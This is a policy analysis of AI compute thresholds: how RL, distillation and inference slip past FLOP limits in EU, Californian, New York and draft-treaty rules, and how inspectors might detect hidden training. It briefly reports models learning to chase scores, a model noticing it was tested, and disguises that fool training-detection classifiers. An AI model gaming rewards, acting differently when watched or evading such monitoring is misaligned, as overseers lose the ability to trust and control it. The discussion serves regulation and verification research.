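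A declaration that covers 90% of a model's training compute can leave out a large gain in capability if the other 10% went to reasoning training. The scaling law from 2020 predicts that spending that 10% on more pretraining would have lowered loss by only about half a per cent. In Epoch AI's comparison, GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and 50% on hard mathematics problems, while o1 at its high-effort setting scored 77% and 95%. The reasoning training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. However, o1 also used more reasoning at inference, and Epoch AI is only guessing that GPT-4o was its base model.

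Epoch AI's other example is R1-Zero, whose score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 RL steps. Epoch AI estimates that this RL used a fifth as much compute as pretraining. Khatri and colleagues, counting chip-hours, put the share at only 3.75%, which would make the gain per unit of RL compute much higher.

Whether the developer in the example has complied depends on what the rule counts, so two inspectors could read the same logs and disagree. If a 7-billion-parameter reward model reads every rollout, it adds 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP and pushes the developer over both limits. A frozen reference copy of the model adds 2.4 × 10²² FLOP. If the teacher is DeepSeek-R1, writing the 8 billion tokens takes only 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, but R1's own pretraining took more than three times as much compute as all of the student's training.

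The developer also chose the model's size with the later stages in mind. If only pretraining mattered, the best size for 9 × 10²³ FLOP would be about 87 billion parameters, by Hoffmann and colleagues' ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. But a model of that size would have needed 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP for the same amount of RL, which would have exceeded both limits. A 30-billion-parameter model is somewhat worse after pretraining, but it needs about a third as much compute per token for RL and everyday use.

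This design may make models less safe. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post for Anthropic, reports that Kaplan worries a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward small base models with very intensive RL. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. Among four Claude models that went through post-training together, misbehaviour scores in automated tests fell as the base models grew stronger, from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to notice it was being tested.

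### Why the gains don't multiply

The compute-equivalent gain puts each technique on the same scale as pretraining. In their 2023 survey, Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of about 10 from learning from a teacher model, over 9 from step-by-step reasoning, over 26 from a verifier that picks the best of 100 solutions, and over 10 from running the model as an agent. They didn't combine these estimates, and wrote that it was unclear how much total improvement the techniques could provide together. If the gains multiplied, the total would be 23,400, and a model pretrained with 9 × 10²³ FLOP would perform like one trained with 2 × 10²⁸, about 200 times the threshold in the revoked US order.

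The techniques often fix the same mistakes. Suppose a model solves 20 of the 100 problems on a test, and each tenfold increase in training compute would let it solve 20 more. With a checker and many attempts, it solves 60, a compute-equivalent gain of 100. With RL and a single attempt, it solves 50, a gain of about 32. Multiplying the two gains gives about 3,200, which would mean a score of 90. But if RL mostly makes the model reliable on problems that repeated attempts would have solved anyway, the model might solve only 65 with both, a gain of about 180.

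Ord's comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its predecessor shows the same overlap in a real model, since most of the gain came from longer answers. Crediting RL with the whole gain and then adding a separate gain for longer reasoning counts most of the improvement twice.

The four gains in the product also come from different tests. The verifier's factor of 26 is from a mathematics benchmark and the agent's factor of 10 from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Even the same pair of techniques can combine very differently from one subject to another. Fine-tuning a model on carefully cleaned scientific text had a gain of about 5 on broad science and engineering tests and over 67 on mathematics. When researchers also had the model answer many times and took the most common answer, the gains rose to over 6 and over 2,000. Voting therefore added almost nothing on the first group of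 tests and roughly a factor of 30 on the second, where it took at least 64 times the usual inference compute. (Most of these are lower bounds, so the factor of 30 is rough.)

Gains also depend on the size of the base model. Davidson and colleagues note that step-by-step reasoning usually helps larger models more, and that many techniques work only above a certain size. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new design reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. Regulators who set a limit at 10²⁴ FLOP can't assume that a gain measured on a much larger model will carry over to models under the limit.

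RL and inference compute are especially hard to separate, because RL teaches the model how to use a long chain of thought. If the rollouts in the worked budget average 10,000 tokens, a customer's million-token task is a hundred times as long as the average rollout. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, distinguishes methods that help only up to the largest amount of compute per task used in training from methods that keep helping beyond it. Tillman calls the second kind "compute extrapolation" and thinks that AI companies are still learning to achieve it. A model without it would waste most of the customer's million tokens, so achieving it would make the same RL budget much more useful.

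### What researchers have measured since 2023

Davidson and colleagues collected their estimates before reasoning models existed. Ruiloba Portilla later estimated the combined gain from the methods used in reasoning models, and reported a compute-equivalent gain of 10 on GPQA, the MATH benchmark and a mock version of AIME. This means that a model of similar scale without reasoning would need ten times the training compute to match the scores.

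A single figure for the combined gains avoids the multiplication problem. If the factor of 10 holds for the model in the worked budget, that model would do about as well on those three tests as an ordinary one trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly ten times the treaty limit. It could do better on tasks where a program checks the answers, but would gain little on questions that depend on obscure facts. The factor of 10 is probably out of date as an estimate of what RL can add, because companies have greatly increased RL compute since the first reasoning models.

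A broader measure than a few benchmarks is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. In a common version of the method, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

Here c is the model's ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Fitting the formula to many results puts all the models and benchmarks on one scale. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that not every model has to be tested on every benchmark. Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The units are not orders of magnitude of compute, so a 10-point gain has no fixed equivalent in FLOP.

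OpenAI's models come closest to showing how much all the later methods add in total. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all the company's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. The index score rose from 126 to 152 over the same period. The loss may look flat partly because of a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens, which makes the losses harder to compare. Ord suspects that the shape of the loss curve is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of test data.

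The timing also points to RL. In a recent post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread, nostalgebraist observed that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The industry's best score therefore began rising faster because companies sped up one after another, perhaps as each began large-scale RL for reasoning. Many people instead attribute Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents that help with its research, and the dates alone can't show which explanation is right.

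None of this evidence shows how much each stage contributes. Epoch AI writes that researchers have a poor understanding of how the different uses of compute affect capability, and understand even less about how they interact. A direct test would start with one base model trained under the limit, then add fine-tuning, RL and inference compute one at a time and in every combination. Shen and colleagues' chess experiments did this for pretraining and RL, but with compute budgets a thousand times smaller than 10²⁴ FLOP.

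### Whether pretraining compute still predicts capability

Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains why pretraining compute has become a weaker proxy for capability. A FLOP of reasoning training can add more capability than a FLOP of pretraining, so even a complete sum of the two can give a wrong picture of a model's capability. That sum also leaves out other compute that developers use. The makers of Kimi K2, for example, had models generate practice environments for post-training, with tools, tasks and grading criteria. A finished product can also do more than the model alone, as Claude does when it works through Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code.

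Epoch AI argues that regulators could just update the threshold from time to time if only pretraining algorithms were changing. They can't easily do that when the sources of capability are changing too.

Anthropic's December post gives the clearest examples. 机器之心 lists pretraining losses alongside scores on Anthropic's own version of the index, which differ slightly from Epoch AI's:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
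|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies measure loss on different data, so only losses from the same company are comparable. GPT-4.5 was larger than GPT-4o and had a clearly lower loss than o3, but o3 scored 12 points higher. The gap on Epoch AI's index is similar, and the error ranges don't overlap. A limit on pretraining loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most.

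The last three rows look better for pretraining, because loss fell as scores rose. But RL methods were probably improving at the same time, so we can't conclude from these rows that lower loss caused the higher scores. Pachocki argues that the other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. That fits the evidence that RL works better on a stronger base model, but it doesn't make the relationship between loss and capability stable enough to base a limit on. Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. 机器之心 reports that growth in the capability index has not sped up by nearly as much.

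Unlike loss, a FLOP total doesn't reflect how well a developer used its compute, and Anthropic's new figures show that this matters. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, that outsiders have overestimated the compute behind Claude. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and some took far less. California and New York both use 10²⁶ FLOP to define a frontier model, and Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June.

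*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites McCandlish's clarification that these totals cover post-training, including RL, as well as pretraining. A law with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore still miss most of these models even if it counted both. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, which make every stage of training more productive, so the totals don't measure how much capability RL or distillation adds. They also cover only individual training runs. Anthropic may have used much more compute on experiments and synthetic data, both of which Kaplan lists among the reasons compute still matters.

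The word "most" also leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks that Anthropic's largest models may well have passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that this year's better methods cut the compute needed by about a factor of three. If so, a developer would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, which is a hundred times the treaty limit. Anthropic's statement therefore doesn't show that the model in the worked budget could reach the current frontier.

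Ruiloba Portilla found that models trained with more compute scored higher at every inference budget, which is the best evidence that training compute still matters. On a test of reasoning over long documents, models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP, the range that includes the worked budget, needed about ten times as many tokens to match those trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁵. But developers that can afford more pretraining can usually afford more RL and better data too, and the analysis doesn't separate the effects of each. The analysis also relies on outside estimates of training compute. If those estimates were too high for Claude, as Anthropic says such estimates have been, some strong models may belong in a lower range, and the advantage of extra training compute would shrink.

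Pretraining compute is only loosely related to capability when models come from different years and use different methods. DeepSeek-V3 took about six times as much pretraining compute as Chinchilla, but its March 2025 version scores about 25 points higher on Epoch AI's index, roughly the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Better data, algorithms and post-training all contributed to the gain.

Training compute can still rank models built at about the same time with similar methods, and Epoch AI expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing where developers use the most compute. A regulator can use such a ranking to choose which models to examine, but a treaty limit works only if a given number of FLOP produces roughly the same level of ability from one year to the next. Kaplan expects the same number of FLOP to produce more ability over time, and thinks a developer could stay at the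 frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run.

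## Rules that count more than pretraining

Lawmakers can close part of the gap by counting more of the computation behind a model. The EU, California and New York already count some training after pretraining, and researchers have proposed ways to count teacher models and inference too. RL is much easier to add than distillation or inference, because it can use a lot of compute and usually runs in the developer's own data centres.

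### The EU's cumulative total

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Recital 111, an explanatory passage that Pistillo and Villalobos also quote, extends this total to activities meant to improve the model before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning".

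The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the guidelines count compute that contributes directly to updating the weights, and that they include compute used for synthetic data and fine-tuning. Developers can estimate the total from their hardware or from the model's architecture.

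This wording covers RL. If a developer uses 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining and the same again for RL, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. But R1-Zero's RL used only about 1% as many FLOP as its pretraining. Counting an addition that small would put a model over the threshold only if it was already very close.

The Act only partly covers distillation. In the earlier example of a student trained on text written by Chinchilla, counting the compute used to write the text raises the total from 4.2 × 10²² to about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Chinchilla's own training still doesn't count, and Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that the Act doesn't address this kind of reuse. A developer that buys the text through an API would also have to guess how much compute the teacher used. The Act doesn't count inference for customers.

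According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model someone else trained takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, it has to document only the changes and the new training data. Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, describes the one-third figure as a presumption. The underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and regulators assess that case by case.

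Most fine-tuning and distillation runs fall far below a third, though Cursor's reported post-training of Composer 1.5 would be well above it. The case-by-case test could also cover a small change with a large effect, but only after someone noticed the effect.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that this total includes the initial training and any later fine-tuning or modifications, which would include RL. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already above 10²⁶. A developer could therefore have taken a model just below the threshold and nearly doubled its compute without the bill covering it.

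New York's RAISE Act, as originally signed by the governor in December 2025, also covered models trained from a frontier model by "knowledge distillation" if the compute for this cost more than $5 million. The act defined knowledge distillation as a supervised technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026).

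That clause would have covered very little. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed, $5 million buys about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In the earlier example, generating Claude's answers in 151 million exchanges and training a student on them took about 5.7 × 10²² FLOP in total, or roughly $40,000. The definition also required the student to be about as capable as its teacher, so it might not have covered a model that copied only one dangerous skill.

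Legislators removed the distillation clause anyway. The amendment published by the New York State Senate repeals and replaces the original article. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the new version drops that clause and a minimum compute cost of $100 million, and follows California's approach to defining a frontier model. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

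### Adjusting the total for fine-tuning and teachers

Counting every FLOP of fine-tuning would create a lot of work. At the end of 2024, the Hugging Face website listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore count fine-tuning only if it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They get this figure from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law. Loss varies randomly by about 1%, so they look for a drop of 2% as evidence of a real improvement. The compute needed for that drop, relative to the original amount, is:

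0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

This is 14.4% more compute, which they round up. The rule is a reasonable way to catch extra pretraining that a developer has labelled as fine-tuning, but it works badly for RL, which can greatly improve reasoning without lowering pretraining loss. It would ignore R1-Zero's RL. It would also ignore all the post-training in the worked budget, which came to 10.8% of pretraining.

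Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two ways to regulate distilled models. Regulators could cover every student whose teacher is above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold for students, since a student can be up to about ten times smaller than its teacher. The first rule would not cover DeepSeek-R1's students in the EU, because R1 itself took less than the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The second would lower that threshold to 10²⁴ and so cover R1's 32-billion-parameter student, whose base model took about 3.5 × 10²⁴. A developer could also keep a large teacher secret and sell only the student. Pistillo and Villalobos warn that stopping this depends on whether regulators look for unreleased models.

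Anthony Aguirre proposes the broadest total in the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human. He would count every computation that could have affected a model, tracing back through its inputs and stopping only where a person had significantly changed the material. A distilled model's total would include its teacher's training, so the student that learned from Chinchilla's text would have a total of 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

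Counting a teacher model's compute toward its students' totals closes the gap in principle, but it makes the total a poor guide to ability. DeepSeek's smallest student model was far weaker at mathematics than its 32-billion-parameter one, yet the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of R1's pretraining would be added to both totals. If training above 10²⁴ FLOP were banned, the rule would forbid all training on R1's answers. Developers would also have to work out which web pages in their training data other models wrote.

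### A separate cap on post-training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement limits post-training separately. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give the full text. Article II sets three thresholds, and Article IV attaches these rules to them:

| Threshold | FLOP | Rule |
|---|---|---|
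| Monitored Threshold | 10²² | Developers must report larger runs in advance and get approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10²³ | Ban on larger post-training runs |
| Strict Threshold | 10²⁴ | Ban on all larger training runs |

Article II defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters, including pretraining, fine-tuning, RL and self-play. Post-training means a training run after pretraining, and also includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect.

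The post-training cap is mainly meant for those older models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP each. The weights of many are public, so a treaty couldn't realistically stop people from using them, but Scher and colleagues think it could prevent large modifications. They set the general limit slightly below what near-frontier models used at the time, to leave a margin for better algorithms. They set the monitoring threshold at 10²² FLOP because hobbyists wouldn't pass it by accident and models trained with that much compute had so far seemed harmless. They describe these numbers as best guesses.

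The definition of pretraining weakens the cap for new models because it includes RL done before any adaptation to particular tasks or subjects. A developer could therefore run general reasoning RL early, call it pretraining, and use the limit of 10²⁴ instead of 10²³.

The cap's effect on RL also depends on how inspectors count compute. The earlier estimate for R1-Zero's RL, 3.6 × 10²² FLOP, is about a third of the cap. But Epoch AI puts the same RL at a fifth of pretraining, or roughly 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which the cap would have forbidden. An inspector who knew only the chip-hours and assumed the chips ran at full speed would get 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is also over the cap.

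The cap barely restricts distillation. Thinking Machines Lab's on-policy distillation run took about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, including the teacher model's compute. A developer could repeat that run more than 50 times without reaching even the monitoring threshold. The FLOP caps also don't apply to inference, because running a model isn't training.

### What 16 chips can do

The draft would let people keep up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. At 8-bit precision, each chip can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Scher and colleagues assume that training uses half of this:

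16 × (1.98 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

| Training compute | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 7.3 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 730 days |

Scher and colleagues argue that small unmonitored clusters are acceptable partly because reaching the general limit on one would take an impractical two years. That argument doesn't apply to the post-training cap, which someone with 16 chips and the public weights of an older model could reach in about ten weeks. The run would break the reporting rule after the first week, but no inspector would be monitoring the chips.

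RL would take longer than 73 days because it uses chips less efficiently. R1-Zero's training used 100,000 chip-hours, which would take 16 similar chips about 260 days. Fine-tuning on existing solutions would come closer to 73 days.

### One run or many

The thresholds apply to individual training runs, and no clause in Articles I to IX adds runs together. A developer can easily split training into several runs by saving the weights and resuming later. In a year, 16 chips could complete about 50 runs of just under 10²² FLOP each. Together these would use nearly 5 × 10²³ FLOP, about five times the post-training cap, and the developer wouldn't have to report any of them.

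Inspectors could argue that a run is still the same "computational process" after it stops and resumes, but the draft doesn't define when a process ends. They could also reject the next large run in a series, since every run above 10²² needs their approval. Article VIII restricts research into training methods specifically designed to evade the thresholds, and Article I forbids activities that materially advance toward superintelligence. Inspectors might use these clauses against an obvious scheme, but they would first have to know about it.

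A better rule would add up all the training that a model and its descendants receive after the agreement takes effect. It would have to treat a student as a descendant of every model that taught it, and say whether a new model's pretraining and post-training share the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. (The model in the worked budget stays below 10²⁴ FLOP in total, so it complies either way.)

### Adding inference to the total

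Pistillo and Villalobos would convert unusually heavy inference into an equivalent amount of training compute. In their example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP normally uses about 10¹¹ FLOP per request. Raising this to 10¹⁴ FLOP, a thousandfold increase, would count as about a hundredfold increase in training compute. The model would then be treated as if it had been trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold.

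The baseline is too low. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP according to Hoffmann and colleagues' ratio has about 91 billion parameters and takes 1.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP to generate a single token, which is more than the "normal" amount. An ordinary 1,000-token answer takes 1.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so one answer would put the model over the threshold if the rule were read literally. Regulators would have to agree on a normal length for an answer, which is difficult when some models write a few words and others reason for hours.

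Even with a sensible baseline, a model's total would change from one request to the next. Ord notes that existing thresholds identify dangerous models, whereas this kind of rule depends on how someone uses a model. If the weights are public, the developer may never know how the model is used. Pistillo and Villalobos also admit that enforcement would be hard for mathematics and coding. Inference can replace so much training on these tasks that regulators might have to watch hundreds of models above 10²³ FLOP, and more above 10²².

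*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) raises further difficulties. Several people may run the same agent in parallel without knowing about each other, and any one of them may get the dangerous result. An agent can store what it worked out in one session and use it in another, so it isn't clear what counts as a single run. Some future agents may keep learning as they work, which would make it harder to separate inference from training.

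### A lower threshold for reasoning models

Ord suggests a rule that avoids measuring each use. The ordinary threshold would stay at 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining, but a lower one, such as 10²⁴, would apply to models whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference. This would cover DeepSeek-R1, however little compute its RL used. Ord acknowledges that the rule would be more complicated and have fewer bright lines.

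Reasoning models were new when Ord wrote in early 2025, but most leading models now reason at length, so the lower threshold would apply to nearly all of them. Outsiders can also turn another company's model into a reasoning model, as Muennighoff and colleagues did with Alibaba's Qwen. The rule would still not cover the model in the worked budget, which is just below 10²⁴ FLOP. Nor would it cover any gains from repeated attempts by a model that was never trained to reason.

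### Limits on computing speed

Some treaty proposals limit an AI system's computing speed as well as its total training compute. Aguirre would ban systems above 10²⁷ FLOP of training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second of inference. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Miotti and colleagues propose the same training limit and a stricter speed limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, with licensing from 10¹⁷.

At the H100's usual peak speed, 10²⁰ FLOP per second requires about 100,000 chips and 10¹⁹ requires about 10,000. A system running constantly at 10¹⁹ would need more than three years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP. If the same speed limit applied to training, it would slow the largest RL runs, and an inspector wouldn't need to know whether a chip was generating rollouts, writing synthetic data or updating weights.

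But these limits are far too high to affect most of the gains from inference. An agent that used the model in the worked budget to process 100 million tokens in a day would average about 7 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, less than a millionth of Aguirre's limit. Even the whole service for a million daily tasks averages 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which would need a licence under Miotti and colleagues' proposal but wouldn't break either speed limit. A developer could also spread separate attempts across many data centres, so regulators would have to decide when those attempts belong to one system.

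### Triggers that don't depend on compute

Regulators can also judge a model by its capabilities. Under the EU Act, a model can qualify as a systemic risk if evaluations show "high-impact capabilities" or if the European Commission designates it. The Commission usually uses a threshold of 10²³ FLOP to decide whether a model is general-purpose, but it calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and allows exceptions. A model below the threshold can qualify if its abilities are unusually broad, and a model above it doesn't qualify if it only transcribes speech.

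In principle, this covers ability from any source. But Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expected the 10²⁵ figure to matter more in practice, because it gives the EU's AI Office a clear cutoff and the office has limited resources to examine everything else.

An early draft of SB 1047 would have covered any model trained with enough compute that it could be expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024. This rule would have tightened automatically as algorithms improved, but applying it required predicting a model's performance. Legislators replaced it in the final version.

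Other proposals apply to particular kinds of ability or change. Aguirre sorts systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would require approval of a safety plan before anyone trains a system that is strong in all three. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for modifications that increase a model's capabilities, with no minimum FLOP. That would cover even a distillation run that used very little compute, if someone tested the result.

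Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent can take without human involvement. If experience shows that action sequences of a certain length carry very low risk, regulators could allow slightly longer ones. This limit addresses the worry that an agent will escape human control during a long task, but it would do little about misuse, since a single answer can contain instructions for a weapon.

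A rule could also cover every new model from the largest companies, whatever its compute. It would include models that those companies improved through RL or distillation, but not models that a small group had fine-tuned from public weights. California and New York don't have such a rule. To count as a large developer in either state, a company must have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP.

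### Selecting models and banning them

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of these criticisms. Ansari considers thresholds a useful pre-screen but not enough on their own, which is close to the role Heim and Koessler gave them. A pre-screen only has to find most of the models that deserve a closer look. If such a model falls below the EU threshold because distillation took little compute, the Commission can still designate it. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer has extra duties but can contest the classification.

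Misjudging a model's danger matters more when the threshold bans models than when it only triggers reporting. The draft agreement allows a dangerous model below the line, with no approval or monitoring of the run if training took less than 10²² FLOP, and bans a harmless model above it unless officials grant an exception. Developers also have a stronger reason to look for workarounds, since a ban restricts them much more than a reporting duty does. Testing the finished model may come too late to contain it.

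Besides the caps, the draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better algorithms, allow only approved techniques in runs above 10²² FLOP, and let the head of its technical body lower the thresholds immediately for 30 days in an emergency. These provisions make it stronger than a FLOP limit alone. But the institute calls it a gamble to assume that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence, and the draft's caps don't count the gains from inference or most distillation.

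### How the rules compare

| Rule | RL | Distillation | Heavy inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute only | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| All training compute | Counted | Student's training counted; the EU also counts synthetic data | Not counted |
| Teacher's training included | Counted | Counted if records exist | Not counted |
| Post-training cap of 10²³ FLOP | Limits large single runs, but not clearly a series | Almost no effect | No effect |
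| Excess inference added to training | Depends on the training total | Depends on the training total | Counted, but changes with each use |
| Lower threshold for reasoning models | Covers models above 10²⁴ FLOP | Covers reasoning students above 10²⁴ FLOP | Covers only models trained to use it |
| Limit on computing speed | Slows only the largest runs, if it applies to training | Almost no effect | Affects only enormous systems |
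| Limit on autonomous actions | Affects long agent tasks | Affects long agent tasks | Affects long agent tasks |
| Capability test | Covered if the test finds the ability | Covered if the test finds the ability | Covered if testers use enough compute |
| All models from large developers | Covered at those companies | Covered at those companies | Covers their models, but not every use |

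## Telling hidden training from permitted inference

A limit on post-training is only useful if someone can check compliance. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows inference and small training runs but bans large ones, so heavy chip use doesn't prove a violation. Inspectors have to work out what the chips are doing, often without exposing the operator's code or data.

### What an inspector has to find out

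Inspectors could enforce a ban on very large pretraining runs by looking for thousands of chips working in sync for weeks. Once the limits also cover post-training, inspectors must also find out whether anyone is changing a model's weights, how much computation went into the changes, and which model the developer started from. The starting model matters because the draft sets a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training of an existing model.

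RL makes the first two questions harder. A chip does the same arithmetic whether it is generating a rollout or a reply to a customer. The generated text becomes part of training only if the developer later uses it to update the weights, so inspectors need records of how the text was used as well as measurements.

Post-training runs can also be small. The RL in the earlier worked budget, at 9.6 × 10²² FLOP, would take about 270,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s running at 10% of peak speed, or 11 days on 1,000 chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 chips for two months would be 2.9 million chip-hours, more than ten times as many as the RL run. A method accurate enough to detect those projects could miss an RL run at the post-training cap.

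### Tools for inspecting a data centre

In the scheme that Baker and colleagues describe, the operator declares what its chips are doing. Inspectors then check that the declared work really happened and that it accounts for nearly all the computation in the building. (Finding chips that nobody declared is a separate problem.)

The most direct check is to repeat some of the declared work. The operator hands over the code, data and saved copies of the model, and inspectors re-run randomly chosen parts of the work on a "trusted cluster" of chips that they control. The operator controls what information leaves the building.

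Chips could also keep signed records of which code and data they used. These records would give the clearest view of the chips' activity, but inspectors would have to trust security features that have often failed. In 2024, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the relevant Intel and AMD technologies alone. If a flaw were in the hardware, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

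Devices outside the chips avoid some of this problem. A network tap can copy a sample of the data passing between servers, but at 100 gigabytes per second it would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Nobody has yet found a way to prove from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program. Power meters and other physical sensors are simpler, and inspectors can add them to existing buildings.

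People can reveal violations too. The published credits for GPT-4 list 287 contributors and those for Google's Gemini list 1,254, any of whom might know that a declaration is false. Baker and colleagues propose having employees regularly visit an office run by the inspectors, so that a whistleblower's visit wouldn't stand out. Whistleblowing may work less well for post-training, because a small group can fine-tune a model in an afternoon.

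Article VII of the draft agreement provides for continuous checks at declared facilities and lists most of these technical tools, along with cameras and resident inspectors. It also lets inspectors restrict network bandwidth between chips to make training easier to distinguish from inference. If the available methods can't give enough assurance, the operator has to switch the chips off.

### Recognising training from a chip's signals

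Training differs physically from inference because it adds a backward pass and updates the weights. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether a chip's built-in counters reveal the difference. They recorded nine readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models. They trained a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, to recognise training.

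The classifier correctly classified 98.2% of the 30-second windows. It also worked on unfamiliar hardware, with at least 99.4% accuracy on undisguised workloads when trained on eight chip models and tested on the ninth.

The false-alarm rate of about 3% is high for continuous monitoring. If errors were spread evenly, a facility with 10,000 chips would produce about 880,000 false alarms a day. An inspector would need to combine results from many windows or several kinds of evidence before investigating.

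Rahman and Tajdari also tried 20 families of disguise over five rounds, retraining the classifier after each round. It recognised every disguise it had trained on. Its detection rate averaged 92% on disguises it had not seen, but fell to 43% on the hardest family. It detected disguised runs that used several chips at once at least 99.6% of the time, though no test used more than eight chips.

The counters have a more basic weakness. The operator's own software reports them, so the operator could send false readings unless the chip protects them from tampering. An external sensor avoids this. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference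 and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

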